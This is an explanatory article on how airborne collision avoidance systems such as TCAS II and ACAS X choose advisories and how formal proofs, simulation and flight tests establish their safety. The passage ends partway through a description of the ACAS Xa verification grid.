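# Formal verification of airborne collision avoidance, and the gaps between proofs and deployed controllers

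## How does a collision avoidance system decide, and what can be proved about it?

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilot or the unmanned aircraft how to manoeuvre. It is the last layer of protection, after airspace design (eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes, westbound aircraft at even ones) and air traffic control. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the current rate for jet transports at roughly one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970, and count collision avoidance systems among the reasons.

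TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, has been mandatory on large passenger aircraft since the 1990s and follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table of numbers that a computer optimised beforehand. The ACAS X family includes Xa for airliners, Xu for large unmanned aircraft and Xr for helicopters. Developers test these systems in flight and on very large numbers of simulated encounters. Researchers have also sought stronger evidence, a mathematical proof that following the advice prevents a collision. The scope of such a proof depends on how the system produces its advice.

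### One encounter

An airliner is flying level at 15,000 ft. Another aircraft, also level but 50 ft higher, is approaching it head-on, and the distance between them is shrinking at 900 knots. The airliner carries the system under study, so it is the *ownship*. The aircraft it must avoid is the *intruder*. An instruction from the system, such as "descend at 1,500 ft/min", is an *advisory* (aviation documents call it a resolution advisory).

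If both pilots carry on, the aircraft pass 50 ft apart. That is a *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), which means two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be collisions. But NMACs are what the proofs are meant to rule out, and the definition lets an analyst treat each aircraft as a point.

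### How TCAS II chooses

TCAS II estimates the seconds left until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a pilot at 15,000 ft hears a traffic alert at about 45 seconds and an advisory at about 30 seconds, provided that the aircraft are also close in altitude or converging on the same altitude. At a closing speed of 900 knots, 30 seconds corresponds to a distance of 7.5 nautical miles. Time is a poor trigger when two aircraft converge slowly, so the software also has fixed distances at which it alerts regardless of the time left.

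The software next chooses between a climb and a descent. It extends the intruder's path in a straight line to the closest point of approach, then projects a standard climb and a standard descent for the ownship. In both, the pilot does nothing for five seconds, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g (the acceleration of gravity) until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 ft/min. Over 30 seconds this moves the ownship by about 590 ft. A climb would therefore end about 540 ft above the intruder and a descent about 640 ft below it, so TCAS II chooses the descent. If a climb through the intruder's altitude had given more separation, the software would still have chosen the descent as long as it gave enough room.

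The required vertical separation depends on altitude, and at 15,000 ft it is 400 ft. In the last step, TCAS II selects the weakest advisory in the chosen direction that achieves this separation. "Do not climb" is too weak because it would leave the ownship level and 50 ft below the intruder. "Descend at 1,500 ft/min" achieves the separation, so the pilot hears "Descend". TCAS II keeps monitoring the encounter and can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 ft/min or reverse it if the intruder manoeuvres.

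This outline omits many rules and parameters that compensate for sensor noise and for variation among pilots, which Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos describe in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). Even with these additions, the system still predicts only one future for each manoeuvre, assuming that the intruder flies straight and the pilot takes five seconds to respond.

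### How ACAS X chooses

ACAS X replaces the single future with a spread of possible ones. Most of the work happens on the ground, long before any flight.

The designers first describe the encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and rewards or penalties. For vertical advice, Katz and colleagues give five state variables: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Using this time in place of the full horizontal geometry keeps the problem small enough to solve. The example encounter becomes "50 ft, level, level, no advisory, 30 seconds". The actions are the advisories, including no advisory. The intruder's vertical acceleration and the pilot's delay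 are both random. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one.

The second step is *dynamic programming*, which solves the model backwards from the moment of possible collision. The designers divide the states into a finite grid. In the final column of the grid, the values are known: a collision state is very bad and the others are fine. One time step earlier, the computer takes each state and each advisory, and averages the values of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols,

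Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, R is the (usually negative) reward, P is the probability that s′ comes next, the sum runs over all the possible next states, and the maximum runs over the advisories a′ available there. The computer fills one column, then the column before it, until every state has a score for every advisory. The result is the *score table*. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that an early version, with up to ten million states, took about ten minutes on one processor thread of a desktop computer.

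The system's decision depends on the penalties as much as the probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert. The system then issues an alert only if doing so cuts the chance of collision by more than one in 10,000. If the reduction is smaller, it stays silent, even though an alert would be slightly safer. ACAS X is designed to balance safety against needless alarms, and Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning to achieve this.

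Optimisation also produces behaviour that surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. In a simplified model that Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted, the best policy sometimes delays an alert when both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, because it is better to wait until it is clearer which aircraft will be higher. The same plots show a region just before collision where the best action is to issue no advisory, because the pilot could no longer respond in time.

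In flight, the system repeats a short routine about once a second:

1. It combines the sensor readings into a set of weighted samples, each a possible true state of the two aircraft.
2. A sample usually falls between grid points, so it *interpolates*: it blends the scores at the surrounding points, giving nearer points more weight.
3. It averages the scores over the samples, which gives one score per advisory.
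4. It applies online adjustments for matters outside the table, such as a penalty on descending near the ground.
5. It issues the advisory with the best total.

The adjustments also handle coordination. If the intruder's system sends "do not climb", ACAS X puts a large penalty on every advisory that conflicts with that message. With several intruders, it rates each advisory by its worst score against any one of them, then chooses the advisory with the best rating.

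### The form of a safety proof

Simulation can estimate how often such a system fails, but it cannot show that the system never fails. Rare failures are hard even to estimate. Katz and colleagues point out that if the probability of an NMAC is one in a billion, a plain simulation needs billions of encounters. A proof can show that no NMAC ever occurs from given starting conditions, under given assumptions about how the aircraft move. It covers every case that its model allows, including infinitely many that nobody will ever simulate.

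The best-known example for ACAS X comes from Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, write its theorem compactly. With slightly plainer names it reads:

(init ∧ safe) → [((advisory; ?safe ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] no NMAC

The starting conditions are to the left of the arrow. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of what is inside". Each pass inside the brackets has three steps. First, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test *safe*, or keeps the old one. Next, the pilot chooses an acceleration that complies with the advisory. Finally, both aircraft fly for an arbitrary length of time. The star repeats the pass any number of times. Because the motion may stop at any instant, a guarantee about the end of every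 run also covers every moment before it.

The word *safe* carries most of the content. It stands for the *safe region* of an advisory, the set of situations in which following that advisory avoids an NMAC under the stated assumptions. For a descent, in an encounter like the example, the condition is

for every time t ≥ 0: |r − vt| > 500 ft, or h > h(t) + 100 ft

Here r is the starting distance, v is the closing speed, and h is the intruder's height above the ownship's starting altitude. The term h(t) is the ownship's height at time t if the pilot makes the weakest response the rules allow. So at every future moment, the aircraft must be far enough apart horizontally, or the ownship must be more than 100 ft below the intruder.

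Jeannin and colleagues assume that the system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft perfectly, that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the ownship does not turn. They also assume that the pilot starts to comply with an ordinary advisory within five seconds, accelerating at no less than a quarter of g, and keeps complying until a new advisory arrives. During those five seconds, the pilot may accelerate vertically in either direction at up to a third of g. In the example, the worst case is that the pilot pulls up for all five seconds, which leaves the ownship climbing at about 3,200 ft/min. The ownship must then stop climbing before it can descend, but it still passes about 150 ft below the intruder. "Descend at 1,500 ft/min" is therefore safe in this situation for every pilot response the model allows.

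Jeannin and colleagues use a separate safety condition for "no advisory". Because the system can issue an advisory one second later, they count "no advisory" as safe only if some advisory will still be safe at that point.

A theorem that a collision avoidance system works would be false without starting conditions, because no controller can prevent an NMAC in every encounter. If an intruder is approaching head-on at exactly the same altitude and is two seconds away, a pilot who reacts instantly with a quarter of g moves the aircraft by 16 ft. Even a full g, in any direction, moves it by only 64 ft, and escape requires more than 100 ft vertically or 500 ft horizontally. With the five-second delay and a climb or descent at 1,500 ft/min, an NMAC becomes unavoidable much earlier, around ten and a half seconds before the aircraft meet.

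The theorem does not establish whether a situation outside every safe region will end in an NMAC. The aircraft may still avoid one, because the pilot may do better than the worst case or the system may issue a better advisory later.

### Three ways to get a proof

The theorem above models the encounter as a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. In *theorem proving* for hybrid systems, a person builds a chain of logical steps and software checks each one. Prebet and Platzer use the prover KeYmaera X, the successor to the KeYmaera prover used for the 2015 result. The rules for these steps must be *sound*, meaning that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. More generally, a sound verification method never declares an unsafe system safe. Because the proof works with symbols, it holds for any closing speed or pilot acceleration that meets its conditions,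 and for unlimited time. But such proofs can be laborious. The safe region has one formula that is easy to reason about and another that a computer can evaluate quickly, and moving the ACAS X proof from one to the other originally took over 200 proof commands. Prebet and Platzer cut this to 16. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the model so that the two pilots make their decisions independently, as players in a game.

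*Reachability analysis* is more mechanical. It starts from a box of situations, say an intruder between 0 and 100 ft above and between 29 and 31 seconds away, and computes step by step where all of them could lead. If none of the resulting sets touches the NMAC zone, every encounter that begins in the box is safe for the period computed. Exact sets are usually infeasible to compute when the motion is nonlinear or the controller is a neural network, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Tools therefore compute a larger set that certainly contains the true one. This keeps the method sound, but the surplus can grow at each step, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that this was often a serious problem in early attempts with neural controllers. When the enlarged set touches the NMAC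 zone, the true set may not, so *Closing the Loop* (2026) labels the result inconclusive rather than unsafe.

The ACAS Xu table is too large for current avionics, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate it, and those networks became a standard test for *neural network verification* tools. A tool receives a network, a range of inputs and a property. A typical property, from Katz and colleagues, is that if both aircraft are level and the intruder is below, the network always advises an upward manoeuvre. The tool either proves the property, finds a *counterexample* (a specific situation in which it fails), or stops without an answer. A tool is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Reluplex, the first solver built specifically for deep networks, is both sound and complete, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani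 and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Soundness matters more than completeness. In the annual competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150.

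Properties of this kind are *open-loop*, meaning they concern one output of the controller for given inputs. A *closed-loop* property, such as the absence of an NMAC, concerns what happens over time, as advice changes the flight path and the new flight path changes the advice. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, states that a tool examining a network in isolation cannot establish that the whole loop stays safe.

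### Where a proof and an aircraft can part

A valid proof can still fail to describe the aircraft, and there are four places where this happens.

A theorem rules out only the event written into its requirement, which here is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The NMAC zone reflects the size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller zones for small drones. The requirement also does not penalise needless alarms. A system that ordered a manoeuvre for every distant aircraft might well satisfy it, but pilots would soon stop trusting that system. Since the ACAS X table trades some safety for fewer alarms, part of any disagreement between the table and a proof is deliberate.

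The model of the world is another, as a small change to the example encounter shows. If the intruder also starts down at 1,500 ft/min at the moment of the advisory, with the same quarter of g but no delay, the two aircraft pass about 75 ft apart, even though the ownship descends exactly as the standard projection requires. That is an NMAC unless a later advisory prevents it. The theorem remains true because it assumes that the intruder flies straight. Sensor errors, slow pilots and timing can also break its assumptions. On timing, Prebet and Platzer contrast controllers that respond the instant something happens, which are easy to prove safe, with controllers that run at set intervals, which are easier to build but must act early enough to cover the time until their next run.

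The controller in the proof may also differ from the one that picks the advice. The 2015 theorem is about safe regions. Applying it to ACAS X requires a separate comparison with the score table, which Jeannin and colleagues made at the grid points and without the online adjustments. Interpolation can introduce new behaviour between grid points. For example, suppose "climb" scores 10, "level off" 8 and "descend" 0 at one point, while "descend" scores 10, "level off" 8 and "climb" 0 at the next. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" both score 5, so "level off" has the highest score, 8, although it is the best choice at neither point. A neural network that replaces the table raises the same issue. Christensen and colleagues check their networks at every grid point, and contrast this with earlier work that certified agreement over continuous regions.

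Finally, proofs usually assume exact real numbers and so may not account for the rounding that computers do. The verifier is also a program and may have bugs. KeYmaera X confines everything that soundness depends on to a small kernel, so a mistake elsewhere in the prover cannot produce a false theorem. In the competition, some tools had reported counterexamples with the network's output missing or different from what a standard program computed, so the organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, discarded the reported outputs and ran the networks again on the reported inputs.

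## Which systems fly, and what evidence approved them?

How far a proof applies to real flights depends first on which system the aircraft carries. Airliners still carry TCAS II. ACAS Xa has had a complete standard since 2018 and is legal in both the United States and Europe, but equipment that implements it has been slow to arrive. The neural networks that researchers verify are research systems that imitate early or simplified versions of ACAS X.

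### What aircraft carry in 2026

Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to mandate TCAS. According to Katz and colleagues, the US rule covers turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 15,000 kg. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets a lower threshold of 19 seats or 5,700 kg. Many business jets and helicopters carry TCAS voluntarily, but collision avoidance equipment is uncommon in light aircraft. US general aviation has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jet transports. The rate is higher partly because light aircraft often lack this equipment, and partly because they crowd around airports and their pilots often rely on looking out of the window.

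The FAA's technical standard order for ACAS Xa (the document against which the agency certifies equipment) took effect in February 2020. More than three years later, *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a set of FAA workshop slides, reported that nobody had obtained a certification under the order or even applied for one. By then the FAA had stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II equipment, and a revised ACAS Xa order was in review. European Union law required version 7.1 of the TCAS II logic until 10 March 2025, when, as FlightGlobal reported, an amendment let operators carry either that version or ACAS Xa. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which coordinates European air traffic research, had expected voluntary installation to begin between 2020 and 2023.

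The most recent official statement on hardware is in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a January 2025 collision near Washington. It lists ACAS Xa standards as developed but no hardware as available for the CRJ family of regional jets. The public record is less clear for other airliners. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, stresses that the FAA approved the system years ago, but approval does not mean that aircraft have been equipped with it, and there appears to be no official public count of equipped aircraft.

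The other variants are further behind. ACAS Xu has had a published standard since December 2020. New FAA equipment orders for detect-and-avoid systems and airborne radar took effect in February 2026, and Unmanned Airspace quoted a manufacturer's chief executive as saying that the orders include radar functions meant to support ACAS Xu. The orders are a step towards certifiable equipment, but they are not evidence that a fleet is using ACAS Xu. ACAS Xr, for helicopters, had only a draft standard in January 2026.

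Regulators may soon require ACAS X. In its February 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA require it on new and existing aircraft subject to the TCAS rules, and require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once its standard is published. The ALERT Act, a bill in Congress, would order the FAA to write a rule moving the TCAS fleet to ACAS Xa, according to a summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). The House passed the bill by 396 votes to 10, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *House passes aviation bill aimed at preventing repeat of Potomac midair collision*. But lawmakers left for the August 2026 recess without agreeing on a final text, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*.

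### The published logic and its research stand-ins

ACAS X is a published design that several manufacturers can build. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, write the standards jointly with regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. The TCAS standard contains the decision logic as pseudocode, while the ACAS X standard contains it as Julia code, along with the score table. A EUROCAE document (2023) describes the same algorithms more generally, so that manufacturers can choose their own programming language and hardware. Katz and colleagues consider ACAS X easier to implement and update than TCAS, because manufacturers no longer have to translate a complicated set of rules into software, and changing the logic mostly means loading a new table.

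The manufacturer must then show that its unit does what the standard prescribes. According to Maggard, the FAA classifies a missing or incorrect advisory as "hazardous" and a false one as the less severe "major". Software that could silently cause a missing or incorrect advisory must meet Level B, the second strictest of the five levels in the aviation software standard DO-178C. The FAA tolerates higher failure probabilities here than it normally would at that severity, because air traffic control and pilots watching for other aircraft offer some protection. These requirements cover how reliably the unit carries out the published logic, while the simulations and flight tests described below address whether that logic gives good advice.

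The threat logic in the ACAS X standard is the score table, and neural networks are only a proposal for shrinking it. The NTSB report therefore speaks loosely when it describes ACAS X as using algorithms based on machine learning. Christensen and colleagues note that the horizontal ACAS Xu table still exceeds 2 GB after its designers reduced it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB.

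The networks that became a standard test for verification tools, known as the *prototype networks*, number 45 and imitate an early ACAS Xu table. *HCAS* and *VCAS* are simplified open-source systems, one horizontal and one vertical, inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. Christensen and colleagues, who use HCAS and VCAS to test a way of combining networks with stored corrections, also measured how far the two systems are from the standards. For the horizontal system the comparison looks like this:

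| | HCAS | Full ACAS Xu range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each aircraft | fixed at 200 ft/s (118 knots) | 0 to 600 knots |
| Closing speed | up to about 400 ft/s (237 knots) | up to 1,200 knots |
| Distance covered | 56,000 ft | about 85,000 ft |
| Advice | none, or a weak or strong turn left or right | turns towards a target track, reversals, combined turns and climbs or descents |
| States per subsystem | 53,792 | roughly 1.2 billion |

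HCAS consists of 40 subsystems, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each subsystem has a grid of 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, or 53,792 points. Christensen and colleagues estimated the figure of 1.2 billion by laying a grid of similar spacing over the full range of speeds and distances in the standard, not by counting the entries in the published table. Their estimate is still about 22,000 times the size of one HCAS subsystem's grid, mostly because it lets the two speeds vary.

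VCAS is closer to ACAS Xa but still simpler. It has about 4 million states per subsystem, compared with an estimated 130 million for ACAS Xa, a factor of 32. It covers vertical speeds up to 6,000 ft/min and has nine advisories, while the ACAS Xa standard covers speeds up to 10,000 ft/min and has about 14 advisories.

HCAS cannot represent the encounter in the previous section, which has a closing speed of 900 knots. Researchers usually choose HCAS because a proof about it can show that a verification method works on a collision avoidance problem, but such a proof gives no guarantee for an aircraft flying at 450 knots.

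### Where the test encounters come from

Developers cannot test a collision avoidance system by waiting for near collisions, so they simulate them. The results are only as realistic as the simulated traffic, which comes from an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other.

Katz and colleagues describe how analysts built the models that preceded ACAS X. The analysts searched nine months of radar tracks, covering much of the continental United States, for encounters and extracted the relevant variables from each one. They then fitted a joint probability distribution to the variables. Fitting each variable separately would lose real patterns, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes, and would fill the simulation with encounters that never happen.

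The usual tool for this is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables linked to it. An encounter model often uses two networks, one to generate the starting situation of both aircraft and one to generate the changes from each time step to the next. Running the second network repeatedly produces a pair of flight paths.

The models also distinguish between two kinds of traffic. If an air traffic controller is handling the aircraft, the controller's instructions correlate their paths, so the model must generate both paths jointly. If the pilots are flying by sight without a controller coordinating them, the model can generate each path independently and combine the two.

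Researchers have also built models for small drones, air ambulances, gliders, balloons and other traffic. There may be too little data on aircraft that barely fly yet, such as urban air taxis. In that case, the model and any safety figure computed from it depend on expert judgement.

### Counting near-collisions with and without the system

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, developers draw many random encounters from the model, run each one with and without the collision avoidance system, and count how many end in an NMAC in each case. The *risk ratio* is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference overall, and a ratio of 0 means it prevents every NMAC and causes none.

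Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of roughly 0.125) if one of the two aircraft carries it, and by about 62 (roughly 0.016) if both carry it and both crews follow its advice. These figures come from models and simulation because actual collisions are far too rare for anyone to measure the reduction directly.

NMACs are rare in the simulations too, so estimating the ratio takes many simulated encounters. *Importance sampling* reduces the number needed by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for their overrepresentation. Suppose, for illustration, that one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, that 1% of the dangerous ones end in an NMAC, and that no others do. The true probability of an NMAC is then one in 100,000. A plain simulation of a million encounters would produce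 about ten NMACs, but could easily produce seven or thirteen by chance.

If the computer instead draws half of its million encounters from the dangerous class, the simulation produces about 5,000 near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Dangerous encounters are 500 times more common in this sample than in real traffic, so each NMAC counts as 1/500 of one. The estimate is still 10 in a million, but its typical error falls from about 32% to about 1.4%.

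This method can go wrong in the choice of which cases to oversample. If a second, unsuspected kind of failure occurs in the class that the computer now draws less often, the estimate for that failure gets worse. Katz and colleagues mention the *cross-entropy method*, which adjusts the sampling over several rounds instead of relying on one guess.

Besides safety, developers count alerts in encounters that posed no danger, reversals (a climb that turns into a descent, or the opposite), and advisories that send an aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. All of these reduce pilots' trust in the system. ACAS Xa looks clearly better than TCAS II on such measures. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and cut the overall rate of alerts by 65%.

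### A good average can include collisions that the system causes

The risk ratio adds together two kinds of failure. In an *unresolved* NMAC, the aircraft were going to come too close anyway and the system did not prevent it. In an *induced* NMAC, they would have passed safely if the system had stayed silent. So

risk ratio = (unresolved NMACs + induced NMACs) / NMACs without the system

In another example with invented numbers, 1,000 out of a million encounters would end in an NMAC if neither aircraft had a collision avoidance system. One design prevents 900 of these and leaves 100. In 25 of the other 999,000 encounters, its advice leads the ownship into an NMAC. The total is 125 and the risk ratio is 0.125, the same as the estimate for TCAS on one aircraft. The system reduces NMACs by 87.5%, but one in five of those that remain happens because the crew followed its advice.

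A second design might leave 125 NMACs unresolved and cause none, which also gives a risk ratio of 0.125. The ratio cannot distinguish the two designs, but a simulation can, by running each encounter with and without the system and comparing the outcomes.

Induced NMACs can happen without a malfunction. In the head-on encounter of the previous section, the ownship followed an advisory that was sensible when the system gave it, but the intruder started descending at the same moment and the two aircraft passed only about 75 ft apart. If the ownship had stayed level, the intruder would have passed about 660 ft below it.

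This is also why a good risk ratio does not show that a safety theorem is true. A theorem that no advisory leads to an NMAC is false if even one advisory induces one. The system in the example reduces overall risk eightfold, but each of its 25 induced cases is a counterexample to that theorem.

### Looking for failures on purpose

An average also gives engineers little help in finding out what goes wrong, so developers use stress tests. In the simpler kind, they pick difficult values by hand, such as high vertical speeds, hard accelerations or small miss distances, and check how the system performs. This method covers only the difficulties that people think of.

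*Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning algorithm to search for failures in simulation. The algorithm controls the disturbances and learns by trial and error which sequences end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). It looks for the most likely failures, so the results aren't filled with combinations of disturbances too improbable to matter in practice. Collision avoidance was among the method's first uses, and researchers have since applied it to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models.

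Each failure the search finds is a concrete encounter that an engineer can replay and study. If the search finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor, and engineers can't tell which from the result alone.

### Flight tests and monitoring

Flight tests check for errors in the simulation. While developing ACAS Xa, the team ran two major test campaigns and flew 279 scripted encounters. Nobody could estimate collision risk from so few encounters, all of which were arranged to keep the aircraft safely apart. Katz and colleagues state that tests of this kind are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements. The team used the data to correct and validate the simulation tools, collect pilots' reactions to the alerts and identify several performance problems.

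The next stage was an operational evaluation, in which the system flew in unscripted traffic across the United States for nine months, mainly to test whether its alerts were acceptable in daily use. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts, which warn of nearby aircraft without ordering a manoeuvre, and in the software that tracks other aircraft. A similar trial of TCAS, before its general introduction, exposed surveillance problems and led the developers to raise the altitude below which TCAS does not alert.

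Regulators, airlines and research organisations keep looking for unwanted behaviour after deployment. They collect the records that TCAS II and ACAS X broadcast with each advisory, which describe the advisory and the intruder that triggered it. Years of TCAS records showed where its alerts clashed with normal traffic patterns, which helped the ACAS X developers remove many unnecessary alerts. ACAS X will not have comparable data of its own until many aircraft carry it.

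### What simulation offers, and what a proof offers

A simulation can run the published logic along with nearly everything that affects it in use, including noisy sensors, slow pilots, interpolation between grid points and the online adjustments. The 2015 theorem of Jeannin and colleagues leaves out most of these. Simulation also estimates how often events happen, which the theorem does not. Regulators need those rates to decide whether a new system is safer than the old one and how many needless alerts to accept for a given gain in safety.

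A simulation tests only the encounters it samples, so its results have a sampling error that a proof does not. Suppose a million simulated encounters produce no near mid-air collision (NMAC). If the true probability of an NMAC per encounter is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about three in a million. The result is therefore compatible with a fault that appears once in 500,000 encounters.

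A risk ratio is calculated for a particular mix of traffic, so it can shift if drones become common or controllers start spacing aircraft differently, even if the system itself hasn't changed. A proof does not depend on how common each encounter is, so it still holds under a new traffic mix as long as the aircraft stay within its assumed limits. If an aircraft goes outside those limits, the proof no longer applies, but a simulation that includes such behaviour can still show how gradually or abruptly safety declines.

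The approval process that Katz and colleagues describe relies on simulation and flight testing, and no step calls for a proof of collision avoidance. They mention formal methods as a complement. For ACAS X, the obvious use of formal methods was to compare a proven safe region with the scores in the table, looking for individual pieces of bad advice that a good average could conceal.

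## What did a proof find when compared with the ACAS X table?

Jeannin and colleagues made the comparison together with the ACAS X development team, and the FAA paid for it. They examined run 13 of ACAS Xa, the newest version of the airliner table in 2015. At about 2.3% of the grid points, the table's advisory failed their safety test although another advisory would have passed. Most of these cases look harmless if the analysis lets the system correct itself a few seconds later. At least one kind was a real flaw, which the designers began fixing.

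Interpolation divides the table into 29,212,664 regions, so reasoning about it directly was impractical. Jeannin and colleagues instead derived a safe region for each advisory from the equations of motion, proved in KeYmaera that an advisory issued inside its safe region never leads to an NMAC, and then compared the safe regions with the table's advice. The derivation and proof do not use the table, so the same formulas can test any later version of it.

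### Turning every encounter into a head-on one

When two aircraft each fly straight at constant speed, the intruder moves along a straight line as seen from the ownship. It will pass the ownship at a horizontal distance n = r sin θ, where r is the current horizontal distance between the aircraft and θ is the angle between the line joining them and the direction of relative motion.

If the intruder will pass the ownship at a horizontal distance n of more than 500 ft, there can be no NMAC at any height. The NMAC zone is a cylinder around the ownship, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall. If n is less than 500 ft, a vertical plane along the intruder's line cuts the cylinder in a rectangle that extends √(500² − n²) ft to each side of its centre. For an intruder that will pass 300 ft to one side, the rectangle extends 400 ft each way.

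On this cut, the encounter is head-on with a smaller puck, and the starting distance is √(r² − n²). Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that an NMAC happens in the full encounter exactly when it happens in the reduced one, so they could derive every formula for the head-on case and apply it to the others.

### The lowest path the pilot may fly

For a single intruder, run 13 had 16 vertical advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot. Each vertical advisory sets either a minimum or a maximum vertical speed. "Climb at 1,500 ft/min" sets a minimum of 25 ft/s, and "do not climb" sets a maximum of zero. Two symbols therefore describe any such advisory: the limit f, and a sign w that is +1 for a minimum and −1 for a maximum.

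A pilot who hears "climb at 1,500 ft/min" may also climb at 3,000 ft/min, so there are infinitely many ways to comply. The proof needs only the worst of them. For a climb, that is the lowest path the rules permit, which Jeannin and colleagues call the *nominal* path. With an immediate response, the ownship's height along it is

h(t) = ut + ½at², while t < (f − u)/a

h(t) = ft − (f − u)²/(2a), from then on

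where u is the ownship's vertical speed at the start and a is the weakest acceleration allowed, normally g/4. The first line is a parabola, which lasts until the ownship reaches the required speed, and the second is a straight line. If the intruder is itself climbing or descending, the same formulas work with its constant vertical speed subtracted from u and f.

Every permitted response to a climb advisory keeps the ownship on or above this path. An intruder that always stays clear of the puck, either below it or to one side, as the puck moves along the nominal path is therefore clear of every other permitted path too. The safe region is

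for every time t ≥ 0: |r − vt| > 500 ft, or w(h − h(t)) < −100 ft

where v is the closing speed and h is the intruder's starting height relative to the ownship. For a climb, w is +1 and the second condition puts the intruder more than 100 ft below the ownship. For a descent, w is −1 and the condition becomes the one given earlier, with the intruder more than 100 ft above.

The region for a climb excludes every intruder that is still ahead and above the nominal path, however high it is. This model sets no upper limit on how hard the pilot may climb, so a permitted climb could reach any such intruder.

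### One case worked through

Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 800 ft/s (474 knots). The advisory is "climb at 1,500 ft/min", and the pilot immediately accelerates upward at g/4, or 8.04 ft/s².

The ownship reaches 25 ft/s after 25/8.04 = 3.1 seconds, having climbed 25²/(2 × 8.04) = 38.9 ft of the 100 ft it needs. The remaining 61.1 ft at 25 ft/s takes another 2.4 seconds, so the whole climb takes about 5.6 seconds. The intruder covers about 4,440 ft in that time and must still be more than 500 ft away when the climb ends. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder starts at least about 4,940 ft away.

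If the intruder starts at 4,000 ft, it comes within 500 ft horizontally after 4.4 seconds, when the ownship has climbed only about 70 ft. A descent also fails, and the weaker advisories do worse. Jeannin and colleagues call such a state *unresolvable* because no available advisory passes the test.

### A formula for proving and a formula for checking

The explicit formula, the one that a computer can evaluate quickly, has no "for every time t". Jeannin and colleagues worked it out by hand from the boundary of the safe region. As the puck moves along the nominal path, first one of its lower corners traces the boundary, then its flat underside, then the other lower corner. Each stretch gives an inequality without t. For a distant intruder and a climb advisory, the inequality is

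h < (f/v)(r − 500) − (f − u)²/(2a) − 100

With the numbers from the example, this becomes 0 < (25/800)(r − 500) − 138.9, which again gives a distance of about 4,940 ft.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that the two formulas always agree. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), the journal version of their work, reports that they first tried to prove safety directly from the explicit formula, which was much harder. Software can in principle derive the explicit formula from the other one automatically, but current algorithms take too long. Most of the manual effort in the proofs went into simplifying arithmetic that involved 18 variables.

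Jeannin and colleagues proved a second version of the theorem for pilots who respond late, and that version also covers "clear of conflict".

### Checking 648 billion grid points

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, reports a small first trial on 4,461,600 head-on states in run 12, the table of July 2014. In 44,306 of them, about 1.0%, the table's advisory was outside its safe region. No advisory would have been inside its safe region in 11,524 of these states, but a different advisory would have been in the other 32,782.

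For run 13 they checked the whole grid. A grid point combines:

- 101 horizontal distances, 187 relative speeds and 37 angles
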